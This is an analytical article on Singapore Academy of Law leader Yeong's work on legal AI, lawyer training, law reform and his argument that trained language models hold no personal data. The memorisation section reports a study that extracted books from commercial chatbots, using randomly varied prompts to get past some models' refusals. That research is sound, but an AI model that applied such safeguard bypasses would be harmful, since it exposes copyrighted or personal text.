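In a statement from Singapore Academy of Law (2025) at the launch, Yeong said all subscribers would receive the new features because legal research should remain affordable. SAL also agreed to supply Singapore judgments to four international companies, LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Legora, from 1 October 2025. Lawyers abroad can now find Singapore cases in the research services they already use. The companies can also combine SAL's material with their own AI tools, which may compete with LawNet.

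The two agencies also built a prototype AI agent, a system that carries out a series of tasks by itself, to help companies hold annual general meetings. It finds a time when the directors are free, prepares the documents and reminds directors to sign them. People still review some of the steps.

### His advice to lawyers

Yeong had described much of this before SAL built it. In the 2023 interview, he predicted that developers would adapt language models to law and that ordinary people would use them to produce legal documents. He also expected questions and answers to replace keyword searches. He advised lawyers to start using the tools, since this was the only way to learn their limits.

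One of those limits concerned confidentiality. The company that runs a service such as ChatGPT receives the prompts lawyers type and may use them to train future models. Yeong therefore told lawyers to keep confidential client information out of their prompts. Lawyers who understood the problem could also advise clients who used the same services.

He also warned lawyers against relying on an AI answer in place of legal knowledge. They still had to know the law and read the authorities they intended to cite, including the cases that went against them. A model could quickly find evidence in a large set of documents, but the lawyer still had to be familiar with the file.

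Yeong was interested in using AI to check work as well as to produce it. He had taken part in research that combined a language model with a trusted collection of documents to review draft contracts. LawNet's question-and-answer search also relies on a trusted collection, but is used for legal research.

SAL has since turned some of this advice into training. It issued a second edition of its guide to writing prompts, held a workshop at TechLaw.Fest 2025 and planned more. It also partnered with AI Singapore, a national AI programme, to accredit lawyers' AI skills and bring AI engineers into the LawNet team. Yeong said in an SAL statement that accreditation would open new career paths, because advising on the rules for AI takes specialist knowledge.

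The Ministry of Law took a similar approach in March 2026, when it launched a guide to lawyers' use of generative AI. In *Speech by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, Tong (2026) said that fixed rules would stifle innovation while the technology was still changing. Yeong had given much the same reason for voluntary AI governance in about 2020.

### Training junior lawyers

Yeong's advice on junior lawyers is harder to carry out. He argued in 2023 that clients who could produce a simple confidentiality agreement themselves would expect more from their lawyers, so firms would have to prepare juniors for more valuable work much faster than before.

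Juniors, however, have traditionally learned from the simpler work. In his July 2026 speech, *Closing Address by Minister for Law and Second Minister for Home Affairs*, Tong recalled learning by reviewing bundles of documents, drafting court papers and getting his drafts back covered in corrections. He also said AI could now sort, read and summarise documents. In March he had cited an estimate that AI could automate up to 44% of legal tasks. If firms hand this work to AI, juniors will have fewer chances to practise, just as clients expect more of them.

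This also makes it harder to follow Yeong's advice to check what AI produces. A lawyer needs some experience to notice that a draft contract lacks an important clause or an answer omits an exception. Someone who has rarely drafted a contract may find the AI's version convincing. Faster training can work only if firms replace the lost practice, for example with supervised exercises or earlier responsibility for real cases.

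SAL's main response is the Junior Lawyers Professional Certification Programme, launched in May 2025. The programme teaches practical skills in court disputes and corporate work, along with management and ethics, and judges and senior practitioners support it. In SAL's annual report, Yeong's message gives enrolment as more than 120 participants from over 50 organisations, while a later passage gives more than 130 from over 80 as of November 2025. The first figure may be an earlier count.

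Either figure is small for a profession with about 6,400 Singapore-qualified lawyers in practice, although many of them are too senior for the programme. SAL reports positive feedback from participants, which is encouraging but does not show that they became competent sooner. A better test would compare their work with that of similar juniors who did not take part.

Most training still happens inside firms, and SAL can only encourage them to improve it. By November 2025, 59 firms and legal teams had signed its pledge to train their lawyers. Firms that sign a separate Advocacy Pledge agree to give young lawyers structured chances to argue in court, with supervision and feedback. Tong praised the pledge and suggested that juniors might ordinarily argue certain simpler or lower-value cases. He also raised the idea of law students spending one or two semesters in practice.

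Firms may hesitate to pay for more training if their juniors then leave. SAL surveyed 289 people working in law firms who were about to qualify, and about a third expected to leave their firm within three years. Only eight chose leaving the profession as their sole plan. Many of the others considered moving to another firm, a company or public service. Training them would therefore still benefit the profession, even if the firm that paid for it gained less. A body such as SAL therefore has a good reason to organise some of the training.

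Yeong also discussed AI and legal careers in an undated radio interview on Reset with Lynlee's *Industry Insight*. The broadcaster's description mentions structured training and changes in workplace culture as ways to keep lawyers in the profession.

The new Singapore Council on AI for Legal Excellence may provide better evidence on these questions. It is to study how AI is changing legal work, jobs and skills and how the profession should respond, according to AsiaOne's *Legal profession at 'critical inflection point', says Edwin Tong* (2026). It is unclear whether Yeong has a role in the council.

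### Law reform and copyright

SAL has a statutory duty to promote "the reform and development of the law". In a July 2026 presentation, *Law Reform in Practice*, Yeong explained how it does this. A Law Reform Committee of judges, government lawyers, private practitioners and academics publishes reports that recommend changes to legislation or judge-made law. A serving Supreme Court judge has always chaired the committee, and Justice Audrey Lim has done so since March 2024.

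The committee has published more than 70 reports, and Parliament has adopted recommendations from about 40% of them. The quickest adoption took three months. Yeong's examples include changes to the law of evidence in 2012 and to the law on carrying goods by sea in 1995. The 40% figure is impressive for a body that can only recommend, but it counts a report that Parliament followed closely the same as one from which it took a single proposal. Parliament might also have made some of the changes anyway.

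Yeong argued that the committee needed to work differently because law now changes faster and governments revise their policies repeatedly. A long report may arrive after the important choices have been made. He described two ways of working with government agencies:

- **The "seed" model:** the committee starts before the government consults the public. It carries out research, brings experts together and publishes reports that help to shape the consultation.
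- **The "tree" model:** the government has already opened a consultation, and the committee gathers specialists to write a formal response.

Yeong gave copyright and generative AI as his example of the seed model. Developers copy large numbers of books, articles and images to train their models, which raises the question of when they need the copyright owners' permission. The committee held roundtables on the subject in 2025 and published three reports that drew on them. In July 2026, Yeong said that a public consultation on Singapore's Copyright Act was expected in the second half of the year.

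SAL has interests on both sides of this question. It publishes law reports and books, supplies legal content to companies that build AI tools, and has helped to train a language model. This work gives SAL practical knowledge of the subject, but is also a reason to read its recommendations alongside those of authors, other publishers and AI developers.

Yeong used driverless cars to illustrate the tree model. At the end of June 2026, the committee responded to a government consultation on a legal framework for them, after private discussions among lawyers who specialise in personal injury, insurance, data protection and cybersecurity. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. As a regulator, Yeong had counted driverless cars among the cases that needed binding standards.

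SAL's Executive Board appoints the committee's members, and Yeong is not one of them, so the committee's recommendations are not necessarily his views. His presentation explained how the committee works and did not argue for a particular copyright rule.

Yeong wrote a book on technology regulation, published in 2023, and contributed to *Data Protection Law in Singapore* and *Law and Technology in Singapore*, according to his Singapore FinTech Festival biography.

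## His 2025 argument that trained language models do not store personal data

A large language model (LLM) learns from text that contains the names, addresses and other details of many people. If the trained model contains personal data, data protection law applies to the model itself, not only to its training and use. In *Nature of Data in Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, Yeong argued that trained models do not contain personal data. He wrote the essay as a guest post for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank where he is a senior fellow, and the opinions in it are his own. The post is undated, but he consulted some of its sources as late as 4 July 2025, so it most likely appeared that summer.

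### How a model stores text

Before training, software divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Reacting" might become "re", "act" and "ing", and the model can use "re" again in "remind". This keeps the list of tokens short and helps the model handle words that were not in its training data. A lookup table called the vocabulary matches each token to an ID number. Yeong pointed out that the vocabulary is the only place in the model with human-readable text.

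Each token also has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to reflect how the token relates to others. Yeong took his figures from GPT-Legal, which has 128,256 tokens, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers, or about 525 million numbers in total. Training also adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the nodes in the model's deeper layers affect one another.

When someone enters a prompt, the model looks up the vectors for the prompt's tokens and passes them through these layers to calculate a probability for each token that might come next. After "re", the tokens "mind" and "turn" are likely, "purpose" is less likely and "step" is extremely unlikely. The model selects a token, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process to produce a reply.

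### Why he thought the data was no longer personal

Yeong drew three requirements from the definitions of personal data in the PDPA and its British equivalent. There must be a collection of several datapoints, it must be associated with an individual, and that individual must be identifiable from it, alone or with other accessible information. A row in a customer spreadsheet meets all three because it keeps a person's name, address and telephone number together, and a query can retrieve the whole row.

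He argued that a model's vocabulary does not meet them. Tokenisation may split "Edward" into "ed" and "ward", which also form parts of "edit" and "forward". Even a name kept as a single token is no longer linked to a person. "Coleman" could refer to Coleman Wong, Hong Kong's highest-ranked male tennis player, or to Coleman Street, where SAL has its office. The model learns only which words tend to appear together, so if its training data included many people called Coleman but nobody who lived on Coleman Street, it would be unlikely to produce the street name.

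Yeong concluded that training counts as processing personal data because it breaks up and alters the data, so a developer needs a legal basis for training. But he thought that training does not preserve the associations between datapoints, or between datapoints and a person, so what the finished model stores "loses the quality of personal data". According to an editor's note, readers should apply this statement primarily to Singapore's PDPA.

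### Memorisation and safeguards

Chatbots nevertheless give correct information about real people. Yeong's example was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who lived at 38 Oxley Road. ChatGPT can give the address without searching the web.

Yeong explained this as memorisation. The name and address appeared together so often in the training data that the model assigns a high probability to the combination. Memorisation worsens when the data overrepresents certain patterns, or when a model overfits, learning its examples too precisely instead of learning general patterns.

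He called this reproduction rather than retrieval. A database retrieves a stored record intact, whereas a model generates a likely sequence of words, so it may get a job title wrong, leave something out or give a different answer next time. Yeong wrote that models paraphrase personal data rather than reproducing it verbatim, which he took as further evidence that they do not store the associations.

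He still considered reproduction a risk to private individuals, whatever the legal status of the model, and recommended several safeguards:

- **Before training:** developers should leave out unnecessary personal data, replace names with pseudonyms, or add random noise that obscures individual details.
- **After training:** they may be able to use machine unlearning, a technique still under development, to remove the influence of particular data from the model.
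- **In use:** organisations can filter prompts and outputs. If they need personal data, they should keep it in a trusted database and supply the relevant parts to the model with each prompt.

Most organisations that use LLMs lack the expertise to modify them, so Yeong thought the measures for systems in use were practical for the most organisations.

### Where a model could keep an association

The "Coleman" example shows that the vocabulary contains no associations, but not that the rest of the model contains none. A list of separate words would not record how they relate to one another. Yeong himself explained that the vectors and deeper layers record these relationships, and they are far larger than the vocabulary. One version of Meta's Llama 3, for instance, has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A table of vectors the size of GPT-Legal's would account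 for only about 7% of them.

Yeong described the contents of these layers as patterns, but a sufficiently specific pattern can function like a stored association, as in his Oxley Road example. ChatGPT did not search the web, and a user who asks for the address does not supply it, so the information must come from the model. The answer also meets his three requirements, since it combines a name and an address, concerns one person and identifies him. Lee died in 2015, but a model could memorise a living person's address in the same way.

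The probabilistic nature of the output also does little to support the argument, because a model that gives someone's correct address nine times out of ten has still disclosed it.

Experiments that change a model's weights also provide some direct evidence. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". The researchers then used an editing technique, MEMIT, to change the answer to "Macron". The edited model gave the new answer, and its reply to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But it still answered "Trump" when they asked about the president in different words.

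In the experiment, changing the weights changed the answer, which suggests that the weights contained the fact. But the edit did not work for every phrasing of the question, so the fact was not stored in one place like an entry in a spreadsheet. Yeong was right that models and databases store information differently, but that does not show that the model stores no information about a person.

### Measurements of verbatim reproduction

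Yeong's claim about paraphrasing is easier to test. In a footnote, he distinguished memorisation, which he also called partial regurgitation, from regurgitation, the verbatim reproduction of training text. He therefore knew that models sometimes repeat text exactly, but he did not explain how this fits with his main argument, which relies on paraphrasing.

The most common test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues showed that a short prompt could make Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, generate an entire book almost verbatim.

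In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this on four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If an unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the short passage that came next in the book, they repeatedly asked for more. They then measured how much of the book the model had produced, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word.

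Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed the first instruction directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers tried random variations of it, for example with shuffled words or with digits in place of letters, until one got past the safeguards. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Variations needed | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|---|
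| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. *Harry Potter* was also unusual. The researchers tested 11 books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the text.

Small changes in wording do not always amount to paraphrasing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports tests of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For one passage, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a version within five small edits of the original was about 86%. A test for exact matches alone would have missed this risk. The larger models were generally more likely to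 reproduce text.

These results contradict any general claim that models only paraphrase, but they do not show how often models reproduce the details of private individuals. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears frequently in their training data, and a famous novel probably appears far more often than an ordinary person's address. However, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that LLMs can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

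### A similar conclusion in Hamburg

A year before Yeong, the data protection authority in Hamburg, Germany, reached nearly the same conclusion under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), also starts with tokens. The example is an invented person, Mia Müller, whose name a model splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would form the German word "Mühe" (effort). The authority regarded this as a fact about language, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

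The authority then compared tokens with data that the EU's highest court had treated as personal, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each is connected to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The authority found no such connection in tokens or in the learned relationships between them.

It addressed memorisation differently from Yeong, arguing that a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence and that extracting real data usually takes a deliberate attack. Under the court's case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the individual by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attack requires expertise and access to the training data for comparison, and might be illegal in Germany.

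This argument depends on how much effort extraction takes, and the later tests weaken it. Coincidence cannot explain the reproduction of three-quarters of a novel, and a plain instruction was enough to extract text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Yeong's own example required no attack either, and anyone can check Lee's address without access to the training data.

Yeong and the Hamburg authority also treated outputs differently. The Hamburg authority said that the GDPR applies to a chatbot's output when it contains personal data. Yeong suggested, in passing, that if tokens and vectors are not personal data, combining them into a reply may not count as processing personal data. He did not rely on this idea, and still said that organisations must address the risk. The idea would be hard to defend for a reply that gives a living person's correct address.

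### The opposing legal case

Nolte and colleagues argued that an LLM is itself personal data if someone is reasonably likely to be able to extract information from it that identifies an individual. They were answering the Hamburg authority and its Danish counterpart, which had compared AI models to statistical reports, and they made four points:

- **Format:** the GDPR applies however a file encodes information. People cannot read a JPEG or MP3 file directly either, but it can still contain personal data.
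- **Queries:** a statistical report contains only aggregated results. A user can give an LLM a person's name and receive information about that person.
- **Accuracy:** information does not have to be completely correct to be personal data. A blurred photograph may still identify someone.
- **Storage:** their experiment with GPT-J 6B showed that a model stores personal data and that researchers can edit it.

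The point about format proves little by itself, because it assumes that the information is in the model. The other three weaken Yeong's case more. He treated errors and omissions as signs that a model does not hold personal data, but the PDPA's definition covers data about an identifiable individual "whether true or not". His comparison with databases also gives too much weight to design. Users can ask an LLM about people even if its designers did not intend it to look them up.

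The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, took a position between these two. Ireland's regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the parameters look nothing like the original text.

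The EDPB wanted regulators to assess each model separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could obtain the personal data of any person whose data was used to train it, either by extracting it directly from the model or through queries, whether intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and how the developer released the model.

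Nolte and colleagues took this to mean that most models are personal data. The EDPB did not go that far, but it expected most models to need a thorough evaluation. Its approach fits the evidence better than a general rule in either direction, because memorisation varies widely between models and texts. It also takes more work, since somebody has to test each model and decide what likelihood is insignificant.

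The EDPB's opinion does not apply to the PDPA, and the editor's note on Yeong's essay limits his conclusion mainly to that Act. But Yeong and the EDPB disagree largely over whether a model's weights can link information to a person, a technical question with the same answer in Singapore and Europe.

### Correction and erasure

Whether trained models store personal data matters most to people when a model produces false or private information about them. In April 2024 the campaign group noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT had given incorrect information about a person. According to *Generative AI and data protection*, OpenAI neither corrected the information nor answered a request to explain what data it had processed.

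If the model is not personal data, as the Hamburg authority maintained, the person can make claims about the chatbot's inputs and outputs but cannot demand a change to the model. The company might respond with a filter that blocks the false statement. This is quick and fairly cheap, but the model can still generate the statement, and anyone who runs the model without the filter may see it.

If the model is personal data, the GDPR's rights of access, correction and erasure apply to its weights, where they would be difficult to honour. A company cannot list everything a model contains about someone. It could only try many prompts and report the results as approximate. Retraining a large model to remove one person's data may cost millions of dollars, and an edit may fail when a user rephrases the question. Even sharing the model would require a legal basis. Nolte and colleagues acknowledged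 these difficulties but argued that they do not change what the law covers.

The PDPA also gives people rights of access and correction. It has no general right to erasure, though organisations must stop keeping personal data when they no longer need it. Rahmat Lim's *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) explained that, under the PDPC's July 2026 guidelines, people can still request access and correction after a company has used their data to develop a model. As techniques for removing inaccurate personal data from models improve, companies should gradually adopt them, and can use output filters in the meantime. Companies may refuse some requests, for example if providing access would be unreasonably expensive.

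The guidelines are advisory but interpret binding duties under the PDPA, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). They are difficult to reconcile with Yeong's conclusion, because a company can remove personal data from a model only if the model contains some. Drew Network Asia's *Advisory guidelines on use of personal data in generative AI* (2026) reported that the PDPC, in a draft from June, had listed the storage of training data as embeddings (vectors) among the practical challenges of meeting requests. The PDPC did not treat this as a reason to exempt models from the Act. But it largely agrees with Yeong on safeguards, since both recommend reducing personal data before training, filtering outputs and exploring machine unlearning.

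### His best reply

Yeong could defend a narrower position by accepting that models store some associations about people and arguing that the law should apply only where someone is reasonably likely to obtain them. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) takes a similar approach. It proposes judging the question from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and can see the output.

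On this view, Lee Kuan Yew's address would be an exception because he was famous. A model may have learned too little about someone mentioned on a single website to produce anything reliable about them. If the company also filters the output, users may be realistically unable to obtain that person's data. This would support Yeong's advice to focus on the whole system, where companies can act quickly, rather than on the weights, which nobody yet knows how to correct reliably.

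The narrower position is much stronger, but adopting it means abandoning his general conclusion, because whether a model contains personal data would then depend on the model, the person and the safeguards. That is close to the EDPB's view. The narrower position is also weaker for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's filters. The EDPB told regulators to consider direct access to a model as well as access through a chatbot.

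GPT-Legal would be a useful test of Yeong's argument, because the LawNet judgments it was trained on name many private individuals. He used the model to show how tokens and vectors work, but did not report trying to make it reproduce information about those people.
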